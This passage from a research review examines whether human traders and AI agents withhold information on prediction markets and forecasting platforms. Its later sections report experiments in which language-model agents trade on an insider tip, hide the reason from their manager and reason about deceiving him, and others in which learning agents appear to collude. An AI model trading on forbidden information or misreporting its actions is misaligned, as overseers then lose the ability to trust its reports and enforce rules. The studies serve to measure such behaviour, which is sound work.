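Networks that Hudson trained on their own score became the most accurate about whichever action the client chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy across all actions and the client's results kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training the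 network in a setting where its forecasts had no influence.

The theory assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Without that assumption, a predictor can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two predictors know that treatment A saves 50% of patients. One also knows that treatment B saves 45%, while the other believes it saves 20%. If they report these beliefs, the hospital chooses A and neither earns anything. But the better-informed predictor can claim 51% for B. The hospital then chooses B, and she expects to win by 0.25² − 0.06², or about 0.06, because her exaggeration is still closer to the truth than her rival's honest estimate. Hudson's two versions disagreed only because of random differences within the same network. The experiments are therefore encouraging about that kind of disagreement, but they provide little evidence about predictors with private information.

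### Timing and sharing on forecasting platforms

Public forecasting sites create several of these incentives and some others. On a site that ranks people by average Brier score, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability she puts between 0.2 and 0.8, because she should expect an honest answer to worsen her average. Sempere and Lawsen point out that this holds even if she knows the probability exactly.

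Other sites add up each forecaster's score relative to the crowd's. Copying the crowd's average then scores better than not forecasting, even for someone who knows nothing about the question, because the Brier loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the individual losses. Days before a forecaster's first entry add nothing to the total, so anyone who expects to do worse than the crowd early on does better to wait until others have revealed more.

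The scoring rule that Sempere and Lawsen examined at Good Judgment Open in 2021 rewarded exaggeration on some questions, although it used the Brier score. It averaged each forecaster's daily losses over the time the question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and if it happens it will do so at the end of the first two weeks, which closes the question. Otherwise the question stays open for a year. The first two weeks then make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports q for those two weeks, and 0 afterwards, has an expected loss of

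0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.74. Someone who believes 10% should therefore report 74%. Dividing by the planned length of the question in both cases would bring the best report back to 10%.

Relative scores and prizes also discourage people from explaining their forecasts, since rivals can use a forecaster's reasons to overtake her. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus left comments on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster told them of commenting less after realising it was better not to share. The low rates are only suggestive, since writing comments takes time and Sempere and Lawsen did not compare these forecasters with others who had nothing to gain from silence. The organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, responded to a first round with few comments by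 requiring at least three from each participant.

### A probability and the evidence behind it

A truthful forecast can still leave out most of what the forecaster knows. Suppose two engineers each honestly report a 0.8 probability that a launch will be on time, while the rest of the staff put it at 0.5. The company can't tell from these two numbers whether the engineers saw the same test result or different ones. If they saw the same result, the company should also believe 0.8. If they saw different tests with independent errors, each result multiplies the odds of an on-time launch by four, and together they imply a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

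Paying for a more detailed report doesn't elicit the engineers' evidence if the payment for each report depends only on whether the launch is on time. Two engineers who both believe the probability of an on-time launch is 0.8 expect the same pay from any given report, whatever their reasons. So if a payment gives one of them a strict incentive to describe her evidence truthfully, it gives the other an incentive to send the same description, even if her evidence is different. For the same reason, the traders with the differing bits could honestly announce 1/2 without revealing which bit they held.

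Proper scoring rules also fail to elicit how firmly someone holds a probability. Two people may both give a coin a 50% chance of heads, one after testing it thousands of times and the other without ever having seen it. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that no proper scoring rule can elicit this kind of uncertainty about a probability.

A sponsor can learn more by scoring forecasts of several related events. If a coin lands heads three times in a row, someone who has tested it and found it fair will still forecast about 50% for the next toss, while someone who hasn't tested it will probably go higher. Similarly, a company could ask its engineers to forecast the next test result, or the chance of an on-time launch if a supplier delivers late. But it has to know which questions to ask. An engineer who has found a crack in the battery casing can honestly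 lower her launch forecast to 0.2 and maximize her expected score without mentioning the battery.

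## Do human traders hold back what they would say if asked?

To tell whether a trader is holding back, a researcher needs to know both what the trader believed and what they did. In a laboratory, the experimenter provides the evidence and can work out roughly what each person should believe. Elsewhere, researchers have to ask traders what they believe or guess from their trades. Laboratory participants do delay in some of the cases where theory predicts it. Field evidence is harder to interpret because prices can fail to reflect what traders know for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

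### In the laboratory

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested the theory of market scoring rules on people. They varied whether the traders' information was complementary, and whether people traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked. With a fixed order, people delayed more when their information was complementary, and prices took longer to reflect it, both as the theory predicts. But they did not bluff more, and the predictions failed when people could trade at any time.

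The missing bluffs are only a small problem for the theory, because silence was an equilibrium in the two-coin example once Alice could post any price. The failure in free-form markets matters more, since traders have to take turns in few real markets. Fixed turns also made prices more accurate.

Jian and Sami also compared two versions of the same market, one in which people typed in a new probability and one in which they bought and sold contracts. They found no significant difference in performance, which is expected because both are ways of making the same transaction.

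*Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions* (Palan, Huber and Senninger, 2019) reports a different experiment, which compared a market with simply asking people. In it, 144 students handled four jars of coins worth about €25 on average. For each jar, a quarter of the students then learned the value of everything except the one-cent coins, others learned less, and a quarter learned nothing. They wrote down estimates of its value, with a small payment for coming close, and then traded claims on the jar in groups of eight for three minutes.

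In the first round of trading for each jar, the average estimate was about 21% too low on the study's logarithmic scale and the median about 16% too low. The closing price was 5% too low in a continuous double auction, where people post and accept offers at any time. In a call auction, which collects sealed orders and matches them at one price, the closing price was 17% too low.

Palan and colleagues expected prices to improve gradually during trading because the traders, unlike the estimators, had a reason to withhold information. But over all rounds of the continuous auction, the closing price was 7.4% too low, only slightly closer than the average price, which was 7.7% too low. One likely reason is that two students in every group held the best information, and equally informed rivals tend to race to trade on what they know.

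The market beat the average estimate because it gave the best-informed students more influence. Their estimates were unbiased and close to the true value, so an experimenter who knew who they were could have done about as well by asking them. A price can also reflect one trader's information without the other traders learning it. The less-informed students learned surprisingly little from the prices. Those with the second-highest level of information still estimated about 20% too low, even after watching the same jar trade much closer to its value.

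*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, tested markets in which some traders had a reason to mislead. One of three possible states was true. Four of the eight traders in each market could rule out one of the false states, and the other four could rule out the other. Four managers watched the prices and voted on a policy. When nobody had a reason to mislead the managers, the contract for the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. In other markets, two traders would earn a large bonus if the managers chose a policy suited to a state those traders knew to be false. That share fell to 75% when everyone knew about these two traders, and to 68% when the others knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulation.

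The 90% figure comes from very favourable conditions. Four people held each clue, and every trader gained 400 units if the managers chose correctly, while a trader's starting cash and contracts were together worth only 250 on average. The traders therefore had far more to gain by informing the managers than by outwitting each other. When two of the traders wanted the managers to choose wrongly, prices still indicated the true state much more often than the one time in three expected by chance. But Choo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Deck, Lin and Porter, in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative.

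### Markets against polls

The largest field experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Atanasov and colleagues, covers two seasons in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. The project randomly assigned each person to a market, which ranked forecasters by earnings, or a poll, which ranked them by Brier score. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others worked in teams.

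Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions.

We would see that pattern if traders were holding back. The insider in Kyle's model trades least intensely when the announcement is far away, while a forecaster with a daily Brier score gets a worse score by waiting. But the polls and the market in the experiment also differed in other ways. Team members could discuss the evidence with each other, whereas the market ranked each trader individually. The polls also benefited from a statistical formula that took account of forecasters' past accuracy.

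*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) reports a closer test, in which the same people traded and stated their beliefs. The project randomly assigned 535 volunteers to one of its markets. Before an order could go through, they had to give their own probability for the event, from 0 to 100. This produced 46,168 order-belief pairs on 113 questions. The table gives average Brier scores on Brier's original scale, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

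| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, then pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the row above | 0.210 |

The best version of the beliefs was not significantly more accurate than the price (p = 0.15). The combination of price and beliefs was significantly more accurate than the price alone (p = 0.004), and it was closer to the truth on 85% of the questions. So the traders had told the researchers something useful that the price did not contain.

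Traders can bid below their stated beliefs without meaning to hide them. A trader who believes an event is 80% likely and bids $60 for a contract that pays $100 if it happens expects an average profit of $20. The bid reveals less than the trader's answer to a direct question would, but the trader may only want a good price and have no plan to protect later trades. About 84% of the orders were at prices where the trader's stated belief implied no expected loss.

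Averaging prices with stated beliefs can also improve a forecast even if the beliefs contain nothing that traders held back. A midnight price is the price of the last trade of the day. Both it and the stated beliefs contain errors, and combining them cancels some of those errors. Dana and colleagues compare the effect to asking the same person twice. The way the beliefs are averaged also matters. Their simple average was clearly worse than the price, and matched it only after the researchers dropped stale answers and favoured people with good records.

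Dana and colleagues checked two innocent explanations for the weakness of early prices. The first was that people might not want to tie up their money for months. That should make prices badly calibrated, but the beliefs' early advantage came mainly from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The second was that people might have placed informative orders that nobody accepted, but adding the beliefs attached to those orders made no difference. Thin trading still seems to have played some part, since prices did worse relative to beliefs when the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wide.

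Pushing prices towards 0 or 1 did not improve them, which is slight evidence against widespread holding back. If traders had generally stopped partway between 50% and their beliefs, prices would have been too moderate, and this adjustment should have helped.

### Better forecasters and a better market

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, repeated the comparison with elite forecasters, people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. It also used a different market, with an automated market maker based on the log score. The Brier scores for 136 questions, again on the original scale, were:

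| | Market | Team polls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Elite forecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The polls were slightly ahead in both rows, but the difference between the two systems was not significant (p = 0.13). Using elite forecasters made a much bigger difference, though there were only about a third as many of them.

If traders were hiding valuable information, the best forecasters should have had the most to hide, and the polls' lead over the market should have been largest in the second row. It was only 0.005 larger there, well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence, because the elite forecasters were not randomly assigned to the two systems. Of the 107 who already had elite status and could choose, 85 chose the polls.

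The change of market may explain why the polls' lead was no longer significant. The earlier experiment used continuous double auctions, in which a trader needs someone to trade with. In the season before the elite comparison, the project had randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an auction or an automated market, and the automated market was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders. Some of the information that traders in the earlier experiment seemed to lack or hold back probably went unexpressed only because they had no one to trade with.

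In an automated market, traders can seem to be holding back when they simply can't afford to move the price as far as their beliefs would justify. Traders in the project's market started with $10,000 in play money. Under its pricing formula, spending it all on one question could move the probability from 50% to only about 66%. A trader who believed the probability was 90% would have had to stop far short of that, whatever their intentions, and there were over a hundred other questions to spend money on.

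### Does play money spoil the test?

Traders in the Good Judgment markets competed for places on a leaderboard and for elite status. Active participants received a gift certificate, usually worth $250, regardless of how they performed. One objection is that people will guard information more carefully when it is worth real money.

Dana and colleagues reply that markets without financial rewards have often been accurate, sometimes as accurate as markets with them. That is a good defence of play-money prices, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a market can be accurate when many people each know a little, and that accuracy doesn't show what one person with a decisive secret would do. The leaderboard also turned both systems into contests, which can distort a forecast or a trade even when the underlying score is proper.

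*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) studied a market with real prizes worth about £70,000 over a year and a half. Its designers gave traders enough points to move prices to match their beliefs. Moving a probability from 50% to 90% took about 240 of a trader's 1,000 points.

The study looked for traders who behaved like Kyle's insider, buying after the price had fallen below the level where they last left it and selling after it had risen above that level. When these traders moved a price, it predicted the outcome more accurately, and bigger moves helped more. Big moves by other traders made the price less accurate, as Kyle's noise traders would. The same pattern appeared in four sets of markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate. But hardly any traders were consistently informed. The trader who met the test most often did so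 in 64 markets and failed it in 42.

This supports Kyle's division of traders into informed and uninformed, but it can't show whether the informed ones were patient. The method estimates a trader's belief from the price at which they stop trading, so a trader who deliberately stopped halfway to their belief would look like one whose belief was closer to the starting price. Bossaerts and colleagues concluded that in the replication markets, where budgets were tighter, price moves reflected only a fraction of each trader's disagreement with the market.

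### Who profits in real markets

In real markets, researchers usually have no stated beliefs to compare with the trades. They infer that a trade was informed if it moved the price and the price stayed there. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, cite evidence from stock markets that trades in single companies have more price impact than trades in index funds. They also cite evidence that the risk of trading against someone better informed is higher in firms with more insider ownership or fewer analysts. These findings show where informed traders are likely to be, but not how they time their trades. The leaked company filings and the ships to Amsterdam are better evidence about timing, since both link the pace of trading to how long the information would stay private.

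On Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, anyone can see each account's trades but not who owns the account. A study by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the study found that about 3% of traders are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right outcome, and that these traders tend to react first to new information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that the study identified 1,950 accounts, or roughly one in 900, as possibly trading on non-public information.

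Reacting first is the opposite of holding back, and it is what one would expect from people who have just seen the same news as their rivals and know their advantage will last only minutes. Most of the informed minority may therefore be racing their rivals to trade, unlike Kyle's insider.

Polymarket prices can also beat experts who publish their opinions. Gómez-Cram writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that, a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets were right 78% of the time, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Some of that advantage may have come from leaks. Sethi's *Trading on Violence* refers to compelling evidence of insider trading before several companies with the same auditor announced their earnings.

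Bartlett and O'Hara examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. Prices moved more in response to trades in single-name markets, which are about one person or company, than in markets about topics such as inflation or share indices, and the moves were almost entirely permanent. Market makers made 1.91 cents per contract in the single-name markets and 0.82 cents in the others, even though one would expect selling to people with inside knowledge to hurt them.

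The money came from buyers who overestimated the chance that events would happen. Market makers in the single-name markets won on 63.4% of contracts, earning 16.34 cents on average, and lost 23.13 cents on the rest. In Kyle's model, the noise traders pay for the insider's profit and the market makers break even, but on Kalshi the optimistic buyers seem to pay for the profits of both insiders and market makers.

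Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, tried to measure suspicious profits directly. They screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets for accounts that bet unusually large sums, mostly in one direction, shortly before an event, and made money. They flagged 210,718 cases of an account trading in a particular market. These traders won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimated their abnormal profit at about $143 million.

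The win rate is less striking than it looks because profitability was one of the criteria for flagging a case. The total averages under $700 per case, so the famous examples are far from typical. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the cases may be coincidences, or hedges against positions they couldn't see. But their screen left out sales, positions below $500 and anyone who kept their bets small to avoid attention, so they consider the total almost certainly too low.

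### How early informed traders arrive

The best-known suspected insiders traded only shortly before the news became public. Six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the US and Israeli strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price still implied a 17% probability of a strike. A different account made its largest bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a few hours before the announcement. Another bought contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it.

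Outsiders don't know when these traders learned what they knew, so this may not be patience. Someone who hears about a strike two hours beforehand can't trade on it the previous week. The screen also selected bets placed shortly before events, so it would tend to miss an insider who had started months earlier.

The type of contract also matters. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. A trader in such a contract may know that the event will happen, or only when it will. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) aims to separate these two kinds of knowledge in Polymarket prices. Knowledge of the exact date often arrives late and expires quickly, so a trader who has it has little chance to be patient.

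Bartlett and O'Hara recount a case on Kalshi in which several people learned the same secret. A relative of Jeff Bezos mentioned the family's Super Bowl plans at a university fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet that Bezos would not attend. Their bets moved the price of a yes contract from about 70 cents to 30 within a week, as one would expect from the theory of competing insiders. The price did not fall to zero, perhaps because the bettors had limited money or weren't sure the plans would hold.

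### Whether they hide their trades

Opening a new account hides the trader's identity but not the information, because the trade is still public. The six accounts that bet on the Iran strike could have belonged to six people or to one person splitting an order, and the public record does not show which. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information about the Venezuela operation to make about $409,881, and *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) puts the number of trades at thirteen. Splitting the position into thirteen trades might have been an attempt at stealth, or it might have been necessary to find enough sellers.

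Other evidence suggests that many informed traders are not very stealthy. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a 2026 study by Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou in which the balance of large purchases and sales predicted later price changes on several platforms. Bartlett and O'Hara themselves found that a run of orders in one direction in Kalshi's single-name markets predicted both the outcome and losses for market makers. If prices had fully adjusted to the early orders, as they do in Kyle's model, the later losses should not have been predictable. The pattern would fit one trader spreading purchases over time, or several informed traders arriving one after another.

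Telling these apart requires knowing which side started each trade by accepting an existing offer. Kalshi publishes this. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 52 days of Polymarket's public order-book feed and found that it doesn't identify that side reliably.

The known cases are also a poor guide to how common careful concealment is, because they are biased toward conspicuous trades. Large bets from new accounts just before a secret operation attract attention. An insider who bought small amounts over several weeks, mixed in some losing bets and used an old account would probably escape every screen described here.

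Cases of people trading on secrets are a poor guide to what the same people would say if asked. A soldier who knows the date of a raid has a duty to keep it secret, even if he is paid according to a Brier score. To test whether pay for profit makes people conceal more than pay for accuracy, an experiment would have to give similar people the same private evidence and real money, and assign them at random to the two kinds of pay. It would also have to record what they believed and what they revealed at each point. The Good Judgment experiments assigned people at random but did not control who knew what. The laboratory studies controlled what people knew but did not compare the two kinds of pay over time.

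## Do AI agents working for profit conceal what they know?

An experimenter can give AI agents the same private evidence hundreds of times, rerun a market from any point, and read the notes an agent writes before it trades. Studying them therefore involves much less guesswork than studying human traders. An agent can conceal information by trading less than the information warrants or by saying less than it knows. But neither proves that it is protecting a profit, because an agent that misjudges the market or can't work out what other traders know may behave the same way.

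The experiments also differ in what "working for profit" means. In some, profit is the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. In most, the agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with written instructions (a prompt) to make as much money as possible. These prompted experiments show how a model responds to an instruction, but not how training it for profit would change its behavior.

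### Learning agents in Kyle's market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put simple Q-learning agents into a repeated version of Kyle's market and trained them with profit as the reward. Each agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. It tries orders at random at first, revises its estimates as profits come in, and increasingly places the order with the highest estimate.

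Several informed agents know the same value, and a new value replaces it each period, so no agent can save its information for later use. The agents can still earn more if they all trade less. In the earlier single-auction example, two insiders would both earn more if each bought 500 shares instead of the competitive 667, but either could then gain by buying 750.

Nothing prevents cheating in a single auction, but in a repeated market the other insider can retaliate. A trader who cheats gains about $310 once, then loses about $280 in every later period if the other insider competes from then on. The prospect of that loss deters any trader who values a dollar of profit in the next period at more than about 53 cents now.

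Dou and colleagues worked out in theory when such collusion is possible, then simulated it with the learning agents. The agents earned more than competitive profits without any agreement, communication or intent, and the market became less efficient. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) summarises the two mechanisms that Dou and colleagues identified. In one, which occurred when there was little noise trading, the agents followed trigger strategies: they traded gently until the price suggested that a rival had cheated, then traded aggressively.

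With more noise, the restraint came from a learning error called over-pruning. A large order magnifies the effect of noise trading on profit, so the agent sometimes loses heavily through bad luck. It then lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops placing the order, so it never corrects the estimate. It corrects estimates that are too high because it keeps placing those orders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. Tran and Yu instead ask whether anyone would punish a trader for deviating. Over-pruning doesn't meet this criterion, because an agent that has only given up on large orders isn't responding to its rival.

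### Restraint that nobody enforces

To apply this criterion, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including all future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to change its order for one period, then compare the rival's behaviour with its behaviour in the original. If the agents are enforcing a cartel, the rival should respond to an aggressive order by trading more aggressively itself, and the deviation shouldn't be profitable.

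Tran and Yu measure an agent's trading intensity as the size of its order per unit of value. When noise trading and the value are equally variable, a lone trader does best with an intensity of 1.00. Two competing traders each choose 0.71, while two that maximise their joint profit each choose 0.53, about three-quarters as much. Tran and Yu convert intensity into an index on which 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel.

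Tran and Yu's Q-learners scored 0.86, but rivals didn't react to a forced deviation, and the deviation was profitable. Q-learners that considered only the current period held back even more, scoring 1.24, although future retaliation couldn't deter them. The restraint disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed, so over-pruning had caused it. Rivals did respond in a market with very little noise, where Dou and colleagues found trigger strategies, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

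The test can detect punishment. In a separate game where two firms set prices, Q-learners answered a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the firm that cut first lost money.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by rewarding each for its own trading profit as it played against copies of itself. For comparison, they tested models that they had instructed, but not trained, to maximise profit. The table gives the index for pairs of traders in two markets, one where noise trading is half as variable as the value and one where it is twice as variable. A pair that was actually competing or running a cartel would have the same index in both markets.

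| Model | Source of the profit goal | Index, low noise | Index, high noise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Training | 0.05 | 1.18 | Habit |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Training | 0.15 | 0.12 | Close to competition |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt | −5.10 | 1.37 | Ignores the amount of noise |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | Prompt | 1.21 | 1.39 | Fixed rule about rivals |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | Prompt | 0.04 | 0.01 | Competition |

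In the high-noise market, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order the number in its prompt, so a value of 0.60 led to an order of 0.60. The resulting profit looked like successful collusion, because it was 15% above what competing traders would earn and slightly above the 12.5% that a perfect cartel gains on average. But the model ordered the same way with no rival in the market, and its rival never responded to a deviation. In a separate run with less noise, the model learned the same habit, which amounts to an intensity of 1.00. That was far too aggressive for that market, and its profit was only 30% of the competitive level.

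The models that followed a prompt held back for similar reasons. Qwen3-8B hardly changed its orders when the amount of noise changed, so the same behaviour looked very aggressive in one market and collusive in the other. GPT-5.4-nano traded about half as much with rivals as it did alone, however many rivals it had. GPT-5.5 played the competitive equilibrium almost exactly. Tran and Yu ran 140 forced-deviation tests on language models they hadn't told to punish. Rivals responded significantly in two tests, when chance would produce about three.

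Lack of skill explains most of these results better than deliberate concealment does. The trader that understood the market best concealed nothing, and the others followed rules that often lost them money. But the trained models were very small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn more sophisticated strategies. These markets also can't show whether an agent would reveal lasting private information gradually, as the insider in Kyle's model does, because the asset has a new value every period.

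### When prices fail to combine what the agents know

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) studies markets in which concealing information could be profitable, because the agents have different information and may trade on the same question more than once. Three language models take turns trading in a market scoring rule based on the log score, for three, six or nine rounds in total. Each starts with £1,000 and knows one or two of three yes-or-no signals, which together determine whether the contract pays. The goal of making a profit comes only from an instruction in the prompt. All the contracts are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that the price will reach the true value in the long run, whether or not the traders look ahead.

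In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 such markets with eight models. In the two easier set-ups, the median market gave the right answer a probability close to 1. That probability fell to 0.73 in the third set-up and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. In April, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the true value.

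| The contract pays if | Actual signals | Each agent sees | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two signals are yes | Three yes | Its own signal | 66% | 81% |
| All three are yes | Two yes, one no | Its own signal | 87% | 100% |
| All three are yes | Three yes | Its own signal | 44% | 51% |
| Exactly two are yes | Three yes | The other two signals | 22% | 17% |

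The last set-up is a version of a well-known logic puzzle. Each agent sees two yeses and doesn't know its own signal, so the first agent honestly sets the price at 0.5. The others can work out from that price that the first agent didn't see two noes. If the third agent's signal were a no, the second agent could deduce that its own was a yes, and would know the answer. When the second agent leaves the price at 0.5, the third agent can infer that its own signal is a yes, so all three are yes and the contract pays nothing.

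The third agent can work this out only by reasoning about what the second agent inferred from the first. Most of the April teams failed, and two-thirds of their markets ended with a price near 0.5. The weaker January models were more often confidently wrong.

To test whether the agents kept the price uninformative on purpose, Galanis told some to maximise their payoff in the current round only, and others to maximise it over all rounds and consider how each trade would affect other traders' beliefs. The different instructions made no detectable difference to accuracy. In the hardest set-up, the experiment could have detected an effect on the median market about half the size of that market's usual error. It could not have detected an effect that size in the third set-up, so holding back may have reduced accuracy somewhat there.

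The shortest markets are better evidence. In a three-round market, each agent trades once and has no later profit to protect, yet Galanis found no significant difference in accuracy between these markets and longer ones. The agents also lost £46 each on average, whereas they would have gained £25 if the price had reached the true value. Strategic traders can make a market uninformative for a while, but one would expect them to profit from doing so.

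Prices can also be poor because the agents make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, placed ten copies of a model in a market scoring rule. If N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, that comes to about 1.4. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone. A fixed formula turned each model's stated confidence into a bet, so the models had no opportunity to hold back, and nobody trained them on profit. A sponsor who saw only the disappointing price could easily mistake this for concealment.

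In a simpler market, well-informed agents did use what they knew. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other in a shared pool for 40 rounds. Each copy received readings of the same yes-or-no fact, from sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended up with nearly all the money. Qian didn't train the agents on their winnings, and they could see only the previous round's odds, so an agent had little reason to hide its bets. The result shows that a capable model can profit from private information, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would trade patiently to keep that information secret.

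### Agents that say less than they know

Traders can also reveal or hide information in what they write. In half of Galanis's set-ups, each agent could post a public comment with its trade. Every agent also wrote a private explanation that only its future self would see. Private explanations averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40. The gap is weak evidence of concealment, since people also write more in working notes than in announcements. More usefully, Galanis had another language model judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it.

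The agents did withhold information and lie, but they didn't time their disclosures around their own remaining trades, as a profit-seeking planner would. An agent can reveal its signal without losing profit once it has made its last trade, yet the first two agents were no more candid at that point than one would expect from the rest of the market. Candour rose instead in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible market lengths mentioned in the prompt. It rose in round 6 even when the agent knew that it would trade again in round 9. The third agent always moves in these rounds, so the pattern may be specific to that position.

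The instruction to think ahead had no clear effect on the comments, but a summary of earlier results did. The summary included the finding that public comments didn't make markets more accurate. Galanis estimates that agents given the summary had about 2.4 times the odds of posting a less candid comment. Galanis also notes that one can't tell from the design whether the agents were unable or unwilling to carry out more elaborate deceptions.

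The best-known example of a model hiding what it knows about a trade is from 2023. Scheurer and colleagues had a language model manage a simulated investment portfolio and gave it an inside tip about a merger. The model traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. The experiment showed that a model could do this without being told to deceive, but the model tested is now several generations old.

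*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated firm to test seven newer models, both alone and in teams of three. In a team, one agent gathers information, another recommends a trade, and the third decides and reports to management. The prompts ranged from an instruction to behave ethically to an instruction to pursue the objective ruthlessly, and one of those in between was to maximise profit. Onyame and colleagues didn't train any of the models on profit.

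| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded on it and kept hiding the reason when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

These are shares of all runs. Dividing the second row by the first shows that agents that traded on the tip then hid it about 88% of the time when they worked alone and 91% in teams. Working in a team therefore made agents much more likely to make the improper trade, but only slightly more likely to hide the tip afterwards.

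Inability doesn't explain this concealment well, because a model only had to repeat a fact it had just used to answer the manager's question honestly. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response", and then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity. But private reasoning doesn't always match what a model does. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, several models wrote about price wars they never started.

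The motive also differs from that of Kyle's insider, who trades slowly to protect a profit. By the time the manager asks about the merger, it is public and the trade is over, so a truthful answer would expose a breach of the rules but wouldn't move the price against the agent. These models are closer to the insider who fears prosecution.

Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, reduced the share of team runs in which agents traded on the tip from 68% to 37%, and the share with persistent deception from 62% to 30%. About four in five of the teams that still traded on the tip hid it when questioned, so the training worked mainly by preventing the trade.

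Models can also fail to keep a secret when keeping it would help them win. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025), models play a party game called The Chameleon. Every player except one, the chameleon, knows which word on a public list is the secret one. Each player says one related word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they catch it, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word. The others must therefore give hints that are clear enough to identify each other but too vague to reveal the word.

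With four players and 16 possible words, the players who know the secret word could ignore it and always vote for whoever spoke first. They would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess wrong 15 times out of 16, so they would win about 23% of games (15/64). Teams of GPT-5 players caught the chameleon 64% of the time but won no games, because their hints were so revealing that it always guessed the word.

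Telling the models to conceal more barely helped. Karabag and colleagues had more success when they changed the models' internal states. They found a pattern there that tracked how much a model was trying to conceal, and strengthening it made the chameleon guess the word less often. The researchers suggest that the models partly understand internally how to conceal information but misjudge how much their words reveal. Nobody trained or told the players to make money. Concealing more would have helped them win, so their openness seems to reflect inability rather than honesty.

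These results are consistent with those from the simulated firm, because denying a fact is easier than working out how much a hint gives away. A trader who wants to release information slowly needs the harder skill, since each order hints at what the trader knows. An agent could therefore lie fluently to its manager about a trade and still be bad at disguising the trade itself. More capable models may disguise their trades better, since GPT-5.5's near-perfect play in Kyle's market suggests that they will find it easier to calculate what their orders reveal.

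### Whether profit is the cause

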